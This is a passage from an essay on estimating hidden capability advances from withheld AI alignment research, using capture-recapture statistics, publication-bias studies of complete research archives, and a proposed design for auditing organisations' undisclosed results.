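If the lists tend to include the same cases, the formula gives too low a total. Lum and Ball (2015) report in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that lists of killings usually do include the same cases, partly because well-known victims tend to appear on both. They re-examined an official estimate that American police had killed 7,427 people in eight years, including 2,103 who were on neither of two lists. Based on the overlap between lists of killings in five other countries, they estimated a total of about 10,000.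 That more than doubles the number missing from both lists, from about 2,100 to 4,700.

In the example with 10 advances, a similar correction could be larger than the original estimate. If being on one list multiplies the odds of being on the other by four, 8 advances are missing from both lists instead of 2, and the total is 16. If it multiplies them by ten, the total is 28. Lum and Ball could use a figure from other countries, but nobody has counted the hidden capability advances in any similar field.

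HRDAG explains that researchers with three or more lists can estimate how the lists depend on one another. They still have to assume something about the cases that no list contains. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues demonstrated this with four lists of civilians killed in the 1999 Kosovo war, which together contained 4,400 people. The estimated total was 9,691 if the lists from two of the organisations were independent of each other, and 16,941, with a much wider margin of error, under a standard assumption about how all four lists were related. They thought the first assumption more plausible based on how the two organisations had conducted their interviews, not on the numbers. They advise producing no estimate if no such assumption is defensible.

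Capture–recapture also can't count cases that no list could have caught. Suppose there are 10 advances that a diligent outsider could find and 15 that happened inside companies and left no public trace. The two lists would still have 6 and 5 entries with 3 in common, so the formula would give 10, when the true number is 25. This is an extreme case of unequal chances of being caught, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that ignoring such differences can bias an estimate in arbitrary ways. At best, the method could estimate how many discoverable advances people have overlooked.

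A confidential list from inside the companies would cover the hidden cases, but the formula would then tend to overestimate the total. The people making that list would look mainly for advances that outsiders couldn't see, so it would share few entries with a public list. If a public list of 6 and a confidential list of 5 had one entry in common, the estimate would be 30, even if every advance was on at least one of the lists. It would be safer to combine the lists and count the 10 different advances on them.

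### Research with a known starting point

The best evidence about unpublished research comes from studies that begin with a complete list of projects and track what happened to each. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, started with the 249 studies from 2002 to 2012 in the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, an American programme that funds survey experiments. They searched for publications, emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies they couldn't trace, and obtained usable information on 221.

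About 60 percent of the studies whose results strongly supported the researchers' hypotheses had been published, compared with 20 percent of those that found no support. Most of the difference arose before any journal was involved, because researchers had never written up 65 percent of the studies without support. Once they had written a paper, the strength of its results made no significant difference to whether it was published.

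Franco and colleagues also received 26 detailed replies from researchers who had not written up such findings. The replies gave information that readers could not have found in the published papers. Fifteen researchers had given up because they thought nobody would publish the results, even if they found them interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two had eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

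The bias can also change over time. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025) followed later projects in the same programme and found that researchers were still less likely to write up statistically insignificant results, but the tendency was substantially weaker than in the previous decade. An estimate of *p* for alignment research in 2018 might likewise be wrong for 2026, since several organisations have changed their policies.

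Even a complete archive of funded studies leaves out projects that were never funded. Moniz, Druckman and Freese, in *Knowledge Production Processes*, started with everyone who had applied to the programme, so they could also ask whether people persevered after being turned down. In alignment research, a list of applications or proposals could show how often people drop projects because they fear the results, which a list of completed work would not show.

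### What an audit of alignment research would need

Nobody has a complete archive of alignment projects, but funders know which projects they have paid for, and companies keep records of who used their computers and for what. Conjecture required a secrecy level for every new project, which should have produced a list. Auditors would have to choose the list of projects before knowing the results, because people asked to name interesting secrets would leave out the dull ones and perhaps the most dangerous ones.

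For each result, the auditors would record whether it was a capability insight, whether the organisation had published it, and whether anyone had used it to improve an AI system. If the organisation had withheld the result, they would record why, and they should keep that reason separate from the record of its later use. They would also need a rough measure of the result's importance, such as how much computing power it saved.

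To collect this information, the auditors would need formal access, and the organisations would have to release former staff from their nondisclosure agreements for the audit. Interviews would be essential where staff had avoided writing things down. An email would not be enough. Franco and colleagues emailed researchers to ask whether their results had appeared anywhere and, if not, what they had found, but an employee who had signed a nondisclosure agreement could not answer such a question about a secret project.

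Judging the results would be harder than it was for the survey experiments. Franco and colleagues accepted the researchers' own descriptions of whether their hypotheses had succeeded, and two people reading the same paper agreed about 90 percent of the time. Alignment researchers' untested opinions of their own undisclosed ideas are less reliable. At least two engineers who have trained large models should assess each result without knowing whether it has been published. For some ideas, only an experiment would be convincing. The organisation could run it privately on a small model, though results from small models do not always hold for large ones.

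The auditors should also work backwards from finished AI systems, for example by tracing a sample of the improvements in a company's latest model to their sources. This would identify alignment results that engineers had used without telling the people who discovered them. It would also show how often companies use published alignment research without giving credit, which a review of secret projects would miss.

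A random sample of withheld results would give a reasonable estimate of how many led to advances, but could easily miss the most important one. If auditors examined 30 results out of 100 and found that 3 had led to advances, they could be fairly confident that the overall share was between about 2 and 27 percent. But if a single result accounted for most of the value, the sample would have a 70 percent chance of missing it. Auditors should therefore examine every result that anyone had flagged as hazardous, and sample the rest.

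The auditors could publish only totals, as Anthropic could for its own reviews. Totals for a small organisation might still reveal too much, since competitors would learn something from hearing that a team of five had one major secret. Combining totals from several organisations would reduce that risk.

Some organisations would refuse to take part, and those with the most valuable secrets would have the strongest reasons to, so auditors should not assume that the organisations that refuse resemble the rest. If those organisations produced a fifth of all results, the upper and lower bounds on the share of results that led to advances would still be 20 percentage points apart, however carefully the auditors examined everyone else.
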